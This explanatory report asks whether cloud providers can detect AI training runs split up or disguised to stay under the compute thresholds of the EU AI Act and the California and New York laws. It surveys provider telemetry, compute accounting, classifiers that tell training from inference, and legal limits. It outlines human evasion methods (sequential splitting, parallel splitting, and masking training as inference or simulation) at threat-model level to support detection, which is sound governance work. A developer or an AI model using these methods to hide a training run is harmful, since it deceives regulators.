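# Can cloud providers detect AI training split up to avoid compute thresholds?

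## What is workload splitting, and which AI rules could it defeat?

Workload splitting means dividing one AI training run into several smaller computing jobs so that no single job appears to cross a legal limit. Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Developers often train models on specialised chips rented from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could in principle watch for training on the scale the law covers. To avoid detection, a developer could spread the work over several jobs, accounts or cloud providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, by analogy with bank customers who break up large transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

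### Training compute, and why laws use it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, using a large body of data. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, the figure chip makers advertise, measures speed. A slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer.

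For the most common kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The formula multiplies by 6 because each token requires about six operations per parameter, about two to produce a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes roughly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold in American state law.

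*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for basing legal thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so may carry greater risks. Developers can estimate the amount of compute before training starts. Outsiders, including cloud providers, can potentially check it without seeing the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a threshold singles out the developers with the most resources. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other measures a law could use, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users and number of parameters. Benchmark scores and user numbers are available only after the model exists, which is late for a law meant to prompt precautions in advance.

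Compute is a proxy for capability, and Erben and colleagues say the link between the two has weakened because developers now get large improvements from techniques applied after the main training run and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Better algorithms also deliver the same capability with fewer operations each year. Erben and colleagues still count resistance to circumvention among the measure's strengths, arguing that a developer who uses less compute ends up with a weaker model. That argument applies to a developer who trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold, but not to one who splits a run, since a split run can use as many operations as the undivided run would have.

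### What each law counts, and who must comply

| Rule | Threshold | Who bears the duty | What counts towards it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | The developer that places the model on the EU market | Cumulative training compute of the model | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since January 1, 2026 |
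| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The developer, including groups acting in concert | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer | Computing power used to train the model | Rescinded January 2025 |

The EU has the lowest compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model "with systemic risk", once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer (the Act says "provider", but does not mean a cloud provider) must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed other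 parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it reads "cumulative", the word that matters for splitting. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities, through any later development by the developer or on the developer's behalf. If a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, the compute used to create those models counts too. The count is the same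 however many jobs, accounts or data centres the work passed through.

California reaches a similar result with different wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also treats the threshold as cumulative. Developers of frontier models must publish a report about each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The governor signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to the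 law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law on December 19, 2025 and a narrower one on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's threshold and its adding-up clause almost word for word. It also defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase missing from California's definitions. That could matter if several companies trained one model together.

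The oldest of the four rules no longer applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It had no separate clause on later fine-tuning. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any such rule became final.

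The duties that apply fall on developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer under the New York act. A cloud provider that trains its own large model is a frontier developer, but renting out computing power does not oblige it to look for large models that its customers train. In Europe, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities legal power to obtain cloud providers' data or to make them verify their customers' identities.

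### A run divided by three

In the example above, a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and divides it into three equal jobs. Each job trains on a third of the data and uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Each job uses 40% of the American threshold, so someone who looked at the jobs one at a time, even with perfect measurements, would find none that reached it. But the California and New York statutes count the total compute used for the model, which was 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% more than the threshold. The developer therefore owes the same reports as if it had run everything as a single job. The duty may arise even before the total passes the threshold. Both statutes cover a developer who has begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount, so a developer that plans all three jobs from the start would seem to qualify when it begins the first.

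Splitting the run into thirds would not even make each job look small enough to fall below the European threshold, because each third is four times the 10^25 FLOP limit. To bring every part below it, the developer would need more than twelve equal parts, each of which would have to pass its work on to the others. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. The figure was still 10^25 in the text of July 27, 2026. If it rose to 10^26, each of the three jobs would, on its own, fall below the threshold in Europe as it does in California.

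Splitting a workload doesn't change the legal duty under any of the three current laws, but it hides the breach from anyone who sees only the separate parts. It could defeat outright only rules that apply to each job or customer account. No law in the table works that way, but proposals for cloud monitoring come close. Seferis and Fist build on a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues under which cloud providers would report sufficiently large training jobs to a central body. If such a scheme were based only on the size of each job, the three jobs could stay under its limit without anyone breaking the reporting rule. The scheme would need a way to add the parts together, which Seferis and Fist wrote their paper to supply.

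The adding-up clauses also have weaknesses, chiefly where the parts belong to different companies. Suppose that three firms train a model in turn, each using the same amount of compute. The Commission's guidelines cover this case even if the firms are independent of each other. As a rough criterion, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The second firm would use as much compute as the first, and the third would use half as much as the first two together, so both would exceed that threshold. The American statutes are less clear. They count the modifications that "the developer" applies, but they do not spell out how to treat a share that another firm added in between. New York's phrase about persons acting in concert would help a prosecutor if the firms had coordinated. As far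 as is publicly known, no court has interpreted any of these provisions.

The European Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. A developer who hid the size of a run and then released an unusually strong model could therefore still be covered by the rules.

### Sequential splitting, parallel splitting and masking

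Seferis and Fist sort the possible methods of evasion into three groups.

In sequential splitting, the jobs run one after another, and each continues training the model from where the previous job stopped, perhaps under another account or with another cloud provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical method because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the training itself. The three jobs in the example would fit this pattern if each began where the last one stopped.

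In parallel splitting, which Seferis and Fist call disaggregated training, the parts run at the same time at separate sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites exchange updates at intervals to keep the copies synchronised. This takes less calendar time than running the parts in turn, but it is technically harder because conventional training relies on very fast connections between chips, and links between distant data centres are much slower.

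In masking, the developer keeps a training job whole but makes it look like another kind of work, such as a finished model answering users' questions or a scientific simulation like a weather forecast. A cloud provider that mistook the job for a weather forecast would not count it as AI training, however large it was.

To find a training run above a threshold, a cloud provider has to recognise that a job is training, measure how much compute it uses, and add that to the compute used by any other jobs that contributed to the same model. Masking targets the first step. The two kinds of splitting target the third and, at least in principle, leave the first two intact. A developer could also combine these methods, in which case a detector that was good at only one step would not be enough.

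### Innocent division

Splitting a training run is often unavoidable and is not in itself suspicious. Large runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of the chips fail. Developers therefore save copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals and restart from the latest copy after a failure. In a cloud provider's records, this may appear as a series of separate jobs, each continuing the last, which resembles sequential splitting. A developer that cannot rent enough chips in one place may link capacity from two regions or two companies, which resembles parallel splitting. Pre-training and fine-tuning also commonly run as separate jobs on different hardware.

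The opposite risk is adding up the compute of jobs that do not belong together. Before a large run, developers train many small models to compare designs. The Commission's guidelines do not count this exploratory research if it improves the final model only through the lessons people draw from it. Three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP from a single customer could just as well be three unrelated models, each lawfully below the American threshold, and their compute figures would be identical to those of the split run.

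Innocent and deceptive workload splitting differ in purpose and disclosure, which chip measurements don't reveal. A developer that splits a training run for practical reasons can still report the total compute, while one that splits it to conceal its size has to keep the total from the regulator and, if cloud providers are watching, disguise the link between the jobs. False company names, or a declared purpose that doesn't match the work, would be better evidence of intent to deceive than the splitting itself.

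### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer splitting a training run to avoid an AI threshold. Seferis and Fist present their three groups as threat models, derived from how training works and from the comparison with finance. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that every legal definition of compute gives developers a reason to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

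This absence is weak evidence in either direction. The thresholds have been enforceable for only a short time, in the EU only since August 2026, and successful concealment would leave no case to record. But the incentive to split has probably been modest so far. The legislatures of California and New York both found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so for a well-known company the state laws mostly add reporting to work it already does. The penalties are also small compared with the cost of training. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while Seferis and Fist put the cost of a frontier model at around $100 million and rising. Penalties this small deter little, but a developer also gains little by avoiding such light duties. A developer that wants to hide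 a model's existence is more likely to split its training, and such a case would be very unlikely to appear in the public record.

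## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's workload?

A cloud provider knows which customer is paying, which machines it has assigned to that customer and for how long. It can usually measure how much electricity those machines draw and how much data they exchange. It does not normally see the customer's code or data. Whether it can take measurements inside the chips depends mostly on the type of service, because on some services the customer controls all the software on the machine.

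*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public inventory of the data cloud providers collect. It sorts the data into five layers, using the privacy policies of six cloud companies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The inventory is therefore based on what companies said they collected in early 2024, not on an inspection of their systems. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, reviews more recent documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It agrees with the inventory that providers track how customers use their machines and design their services to keep themselves out of customers' content. Lu did not examine power or chip measurements in any detail, so the 2024 interviews remain the main evidence for those.

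### From the customer's name to the customer's code

Customer identity is the easiest information to falsify. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details, phone numbers, IP addresses and device identifiers, and sometimes government identity documents. These records show who claims to be renting the machines but not what the machines are used for. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information, and by 2024 websites were advertising AI-generated photographs of false identity cards. Know-your-customer checks, which verify who owns or controls a customer, are meant to make faking an identity harder.

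Billing records are much harder to falsify because the provider creates them. They list the type and number of chips a customer rented and for how many hours. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. They may charge by the second, hour or month, depending on the contract. Heim and colleagues rate these records as "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter.

These records make large jobs visible. One of the three jobs in the earlier example, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 116 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100. No customer can hide an order of that size from the company that fills it, although the customer could divide it among several accounts or companies. But the records show only how much computing the customer could have done. The same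 chips could have trained one large model or many small ones, or run a finished model for its users. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring based on billing and similar records as deployable now, but says its main weakness is incompleteness, since each provider holds only its own records.

The next layer is telemetry, the routine measurement of running machines across a whole cluster, including power draw and the traffic between servers. Power draw shows whether machines are working or idle, and traffic shows which are working together. In their main table, Heim and colleagues list these measurements as already collected for maintenance and to monitor the health of the service, but in a more detailed appendix table they write that "some" providers collect them. The safer reading is that the tools exist and providers vary in whether they use them. A customer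 cannot tamper with the provider's measurements, but it can change the workload so that they look less typical of training. Heim and colleagues expect this to make the workload slower or more expensive.

Measurements inside each server, such as how busy a chip's processing cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory, are more informative. Chips also have performance counters, which count events such as instructions executed. Counts broken down by numerical precision are especially useful, because AI training usually uses less precise numbers than scientific simulation. Some providers already collect the simpler measurements, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research using such data from their own clusters. According to Heim and colleagues, reading an individual customer's precision counters would be unusual, and the provider would have to explain the practice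 clearly in its terms of service. Ansari adds that the H100's counters were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering, so they are weak evidence when a customer is trying to deceive the provider.

The last layer is the code, the training data and the settings of the training run. A provider that could see these would hardly need the other four layers, since it could read off the number of parameters and tokens and calculate the compute. Providers design their services so that they normally cannot inspect or keep this information. Heim and colleagues list a much narrower check, watching for changes to the model's parameters in memory, as also not currently possible. Training has to rewrite the parameters repeatedly, while using a finished model to answer questions does not change them, so these changes would be a sign of training that is difficult to disguise.

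### How the type of service changes the view

A customer can rent anything from a service that runs training jobs on its behalf to a cluster it operates itself. The more of the software the customer runs, the less the provider can measure from inside the machines.

| Service | Who runs the operating system | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Managed training platform | Provider | When each job starts and stops, its chip and memory use, and all outside measurements |
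| Virtual machine | Customer, above a layer of provider software | Machine assignments and outside measurements; chip use in some arrangements |
| Bare machine | Customer | Machine assignments, power and network traffic; chip measurements only with the customer's help |
| Long lease of a whole cluster | Usually the customer | Size and length of the lease, power, and traffic on whatever network the provider still runs |

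On a managed platform, the customer submits a training job and the provider's software finds machines for it, starts it and shuts it down. The provider therefore knows that the customer asked for training and when each job starts and ends. A developer trying to hide a large run would have little reason to choose this service.

A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer that runs on a physical one. The provider controls the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and separates customers from each other. Heim and colleagues mention the hypervisor as a possible place to take measurements. But providers commonly give a virtual machine direct control of its AI chips to avoid slowing them down. The software that operates the chips then runs on the customer's side.

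When a customer rents a bare machine, or "bare metal", the customer is responsible for all the software, and the provider is responsible for the building, the power supply and the network. A long lease can also hide the boundaries between jobs from the provider. If a company rents 20,000 chips for a year and schedules its own work, the billing record may contain a single entry. The company could train one model after another, or keep training the same model for months, without placing a new order. It would not need to split up its training to keep the provider from seeing one obvious large job.

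Large AI workloads generally run on machines dedicated to one customer, where the provider can see less of what is running. But very few customers rent at this scale, and a provider that cannot tell what a lease is for still knows who holds it and could ask them.

### When the customer controls the operating system

Chip makers supply software that reads a chip's telemetry, such as Nvidia's NVML and AMD's ROCm SMI. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), these tools report the power draw of a chip's circuit board several times a second. They normally work through the chip's driver, the program that lets an operating system control the chip. Whoever runs the operating system therefore decides whether the tools run and who receives the results.

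If the customer controls the system, the provider generally cannot read detailed chip telemetry without help. Heim and colleagues mark both chip use and performance counters as difficult to collect on bare-metal machines. A provider could require a monitoring program in the contract, but the program would run on a system the customer controls, so a dishonest customer might be able to stop it or feed it false readings.

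A provider can still measure a server's power use from outside the customer's operating system. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that stays on regardless of which operating system the customer installs, and server racks have power units with their own meters. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) classes the data from both as coarse. Separate power meters can be more accurate, but they need dedicated equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster. Heim and colleagues include power among the measurements available without privileged access to a server's software, in some cases for individual chips. They caution that power does not rise in proportion to computation, so a provider would have to calibrate its readings for each type of chip.

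Some research computing centres already use measurements of this kind. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes a system at the French supercomputer Jean Zay that gathers readings every ten seconds and matches them to individual jobs to estimate their carbon emissions. Grid'5000, a French research network, combines external power meters with readings from inside the processors. These examples show that the measurements are practical, but a research centre normally runs the scheduler, so it has a list of jobs to match them to. A cloud provider that leases bare machines may have only a record of power use over time.

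The network is the other main source of information, since the provider controls it even when renting out bare machines. Its switches can record how much data each server sends, where and when. These records are enough to show that a group of servers is working on the same task, even if the provider can't tell what the task is. Traffic to the outside world can suggest that machines elsewhere are taking part. Data that moves between chips inside one server never reaches the switches, so the provider misses some of the heaviest communication.

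More powerful outside measurements may become possible. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how rival states could check each other's large data centres. One option is a network tap that copies the data passing between chips, which a switch would ordinarily only count. Another is a set of power meters and similar sensors, whose readings inspectors would compare with the work the operator had declared. Some versions of both could be added to existing chips. But researchers have yet to work out how to confirm from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared workload, or how to predict a workload's power signature accurately enough to check the readings against it. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around such devices until those problems are closer to being solved. They assume a state determined to cheat, which would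 be harder to catch than most cloud customers, but many of the devices have also never been built or stress-tested.

### Encryption and confidential computing

AWS, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data in storage and as it travels over a network, and take further steps to keep the provider from accessing it. On AWS and Azure, customers can hold the encryption keys themselves, so the provider cannot read the stored files.

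Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data during computation, because a chip has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data at this stage by running the work inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that keeps data and code hidden even from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia's H100 has such an environment, as do data-centre processors from Intel and AMD. Lu reports that all three large providers sell confidential computing and that Google promotes it for AI work in particular. In the AWS version, AWS staff can carry out maintenance only through a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

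Confidential computing hides the content of a job far better than its size. The provider still knows how many chips it has assigned and for how long. It can also still measure the power the chips draw and the traffic between servers, even if it can't read that traffic. A provider that relied on billing and outside measurements would therefore lose little if a customer turned confidential computing on. It would lose the option of inspecting code and data, which it has mostly promised not to do.

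The same hardware could also help a customer prove something about a job, through a process called attestation. The chip records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should hold. A cloud provider or regulator can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If that program was written to report one fact about the job, such as the number of operations performed, the provider or regulator learns only that fact.

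This could be valuable to a developer under suspicion. A customer that really had trained three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each might be able to prove, without showing anyone the models, that each job started from random parameters and not from the previous job's model.

Nobody has yet established such proofs for large commercial training runs. Heim and colleagues found less research on proving facts about training than on auditing finished models, and one proposed method for verifying training data required the developer to share sensitive information with the checker. Baker and colleagues also warn that insecure hardware or an untrustworthy supplier could undermine the signature itself. Attestation could clear honest customers, but a customer hiding a training run will not volunteer proof of it. To expose such customers, a provider would have to require attestation from everyone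 who rents enough chips and treat a refusal as a reason to investigate.

### What providers have promised their customers

AWS says it does not access or use customer content without consent, and discloses it only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says it builds no back doors into its products. Google is less explicit. Its terms allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, but also commit it to security measures that include encryption.

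These promises mainly concern content. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of models their customers train, but they do monitor the use of their machines for performance, capacity and security. Heim and colleagues think that providers could use operational measurements for AI oversight without departing far from their existing policies, as long as the terms of service state what they collect and how they use it. That seems right about collecting the data, but using it for oversight would be a larger change. A customer who accepts power monitoring for maintenance has not obviously agreed to let the provider use the readings to report its training runs to a government.

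The AWS and Google acceptable use policies both prohibit illegal activity, and AWS reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. But training a very large model is legal, so these bans would apply only if the developer had failed to meet the legal duties that come with training one.

### Limits in American constitutional law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that monitors its own machines for its own reasons. But if the company searches mainly on the government's behalf, courts may treat it as a government agent and hold it to the same limits.

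The closest precedents involve technology companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires them to report any they find, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its customers' files. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

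Lu applies the same reasoning to the Commerce Department's unfinished rule on foreign customers. As proposed in 2024, the rule would have required cloud providers to report certain large training runs they knew about, but not to search for them. Lu concludes that this would not have made providers government agents. If they had a duty to monitor actively, it would be harder to argue that they were acting as private businesses, especially if they had never done such monitoring before. But a provider is unlikely to know about a split run unless it looks for one, so a duty to report only known runs would be legally safer but would miss many of the cases that matter.

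The problem may not arise for basic usage records, because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys, and logs of its use, the same way. If they do, the government could obtain these records without conducting a Fourth Amendment search, even if the provider was acting as the government's agent.

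The Supreme Court has not decided, however, whether customers can reasonably expect privacy in encrypted content. It has become more protective of digital information, requiring a warrant to search an arrested person's phone in *Riley v. California* (2014) and limiting the third-party doctrine for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Lu argues that customers who encrypt training data can reasonably expect privacy because encrypting it is equivalent to locking it in a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued the opposite, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which makes a message hard to understand without giving its author a right to privacy.

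Detailed telemetry fits neither category neatly. Lu puts the processing power used and the duration of training on the permissible side, but fine measurements can reveal more than how much computing a customer used. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* describes an attack called GateBleed, which exploits tiny delays as parts of a chip power back up and could reveal information about a model's internal workings and the data behind it. Public cloud companies restrict access to hardware telemetry because of risks like this. A customer might also cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house. The comparison is imperfect because the ruling depended heavily on the privacy of the home, and a cloud provider would be measuring its own equipment. Still, a daily power total is easier to justify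 treating as an ordinary business record than a detailed trace of every chip.

The government may usually repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but it needs one to go further. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed. If an automated detector flagged a training job, officials in some parts of the country might therefore need a warrant to examine the underlying data.

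Cloud providers could try to avoid these disputes by having customers consent to monitoring in advance, but courts are also divided on whether this works. One federal court found that a user had agreed to Microsoft's scanning of his files by accepting its terms, while an appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that similar terms did not remove a customer's expectation of privacy in his emails. Specific wording seems to help. In another case, a judge accepted consent where the terms clearly said the company would actively assist law enforcement, but rejected it where they mentioned the subject only in passing. According to Lu, none of the three large cloud providers explicitly says in its terms that it will monitor content for law enforcement.

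The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Lu thinks courts would probably uphold a duty to report plain facts, such as the size and date of a training run. A duty to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous would be more vulnerable to challenge because it calls for an opinion. An order to build a way around encryption would be even more vulnerable if courts accept Lu's argument that it forces a company to write code that contradicts its own promises. Lu therefore recommends restricting monitoring to objective usage data, and acknowledges that regulators would learn less as a result.

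### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, such as the names, addresses and online identifiers of a customer's staff. Power readings from a company's rented chips reveal little about any person, so they will often fall outside the regulation, though linking them to a named user's account could bring them within it. Heim and colleagues stress that providers need a legal basis for each purpose they process personal data for. Providers therefore can't automatically use information collected for billing to monitor AI training. If they removed names from records before sharing them, their method would have to meet the GDPR's standards.

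European privacy law also complicates sending such records to the United States. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data there, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. In 2024, privacy groups were already planning to challenge the replacement. Heim and colleagues, writing that year, suggest that an American cloud provider could instead report a European customer to the authorities in the customer's country, who would then share some information with the US government.

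A European regulator enforcing the EU AI Act would avoid much of the transfer problem, but might lack the power to demand the records, as Erben and colleagues noted. The EU already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy use and data traffic. Those figures cover a whole site, so a regulator could use them to tell that a data centre is large and busy, but not which customer is using it.

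## Can a provider recognise AI training and measure its compute?

A cloud provider can use its billing records to calculate the most compute a customer could have used, though actual use may be less than half of that. Recognising training is harder, but researchers made rapid progress on it in 2026. Their classifiers identify training on a single machine with 97% to 98% accuracy, but are less accurate against some deliberate attempts to disguise it. The researchers did not test them on a real cluster of thousands of chips.

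### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a job has used. A provider starts from the hardware:

C ≈ N × S × U × T

N is the number of chips, S is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and T is the time in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches on average. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

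A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour at 40% utilisation. At that rate, reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of that, or about 2,900 chips for 100 days.

The developer can also calculate the total from the model, using the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × training tokens. The earlier example of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take 83 million hours on the same chips. In models where each token passes through only part of the network, the developer should count only the parameters that each token uses, so the total can be much smaller than if all parameters were counted.

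A provider normally doesn't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, but it could ask the customer to declare both. It could then compare the compute they imply with an estimate based on the chips used. Suppose the customer's chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, but the declared model needed only 2.5 × 10^25. That is 10% utilisation, which is very low for a large training run. The customer may have left chips idle, run experiments, served users or trained a second model, so the provider would have good reason to ask how it used the remaining capacity.

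### How large the error is

Billing records give the number of chips and the hours. The chip maker publishes the peak speed, but this depends on how precise the numbers in the calculation are. On recent Nvidia chips, halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain input, since the records don't contain it. For the lease of 29,000 chips for 100 days, it makes this much difference:

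| Average utilisation | Operations performed | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^25 | Below |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | About equal |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 | Above |
| 100% (theoretical maximum) | 2.5 × 10^26 | Above |

A provider that has only billing records therefore can't tell whether this customer crossed the threshold. It can be much more confident about smaller leases. In 100 days, 2,900 chips can perform at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the customer could not have reached the American threshold on that lease alone, even if it had doubled the chips' speed by using less precise numbers.

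Published estimates also vary. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the same utilisation and duration give about 38,000.

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, estimated from billing records, from an empirical one, estimated from measurements of the hardware. A provider with access to the chips' performance counters can count operations instead of assuming a utilisation rate. The figure that Nvidia's software calls GPU utilisation is no substitute for this count, because it measures the share of time in which the chip was doing any work at all. A chip can show nearly 100% while performing 40% of the operations it is capable of. Even an exact count is only an upper limit on the compute that went into a particular model, because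 some of the operations may belong to other work or to training that the developer had to repeat after a failure.

Heim and colleagues advise providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that rents 29,000 chips for 33 days performs only about a third of 10^26 operations, but at a rate that would reach the threshold in 100 days. Few customers need a cluster that fast, so its size alone is a reason to look more closely. Executive Order 14110 similarly required owners to report any cluster with a fast internal network and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 of the chips in the example, so the rule would not have covered a cluster of 29,000.

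Future chips could count operations in a way that customers cannot alter. Ansari reviews three designs. One would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each tracking how much more computation the owner is allowed to perform. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The cheapest would adapt the chips' existing performance counters, though these are vulnerable to tampering. Ansari judges that this kind of metering still needs research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips would have it.

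### Why training differs from other work

Compute accounting measures the size of a job but not its purpose. Providers can try to identify the purpose through workload classification, which usually means determining whether a job is AI work and, if so, whether it is training or inference (using a finished model to produce answers). A provider does not need to classify every job, because very few customers rent enough chips to approach a threshold.

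During inference, data passes through the model in one direction, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error, and an update, which changes the parameters. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations in the rule of thumb, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that it also needs about three times as much energy. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period, but cannot avoid it without giving up part of the training.

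Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a chip and found that the update step made training stand out most. The update shows up as a short, deep dip in power, and they expect its speed to depend more on the chip's memory than on its processing cores.

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, and none can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. Each cycle lasts about a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Inference also runs in steps, but a busy service keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones, so its power use has no regular cycle.

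Over longer periods, the load from training looks steady because the same cycle repeats for weeks, while the load on an inference service rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues add two signs from network traffic. Machines in a training run exchange data in fixed patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the work, and they communicate relatively little with the outside internet, whereas an inference service constantly receives questions and sends back answers.

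None of these signs is conclusive. Rahman and Tajdari checked one simple measure, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. When a language model reads a long prompt before answering, for instance, the ratio can match that of training almost exactly. A reliable classifier therefore has to combine several signals and look at how they change over time.

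### Earlier classifiers

Researchers were classifying computing jobs years before they began to test whether customers could hide training. In 2022, the MIT SuperCloud project released measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and classifiers built on this data reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clouds, because the MIT researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

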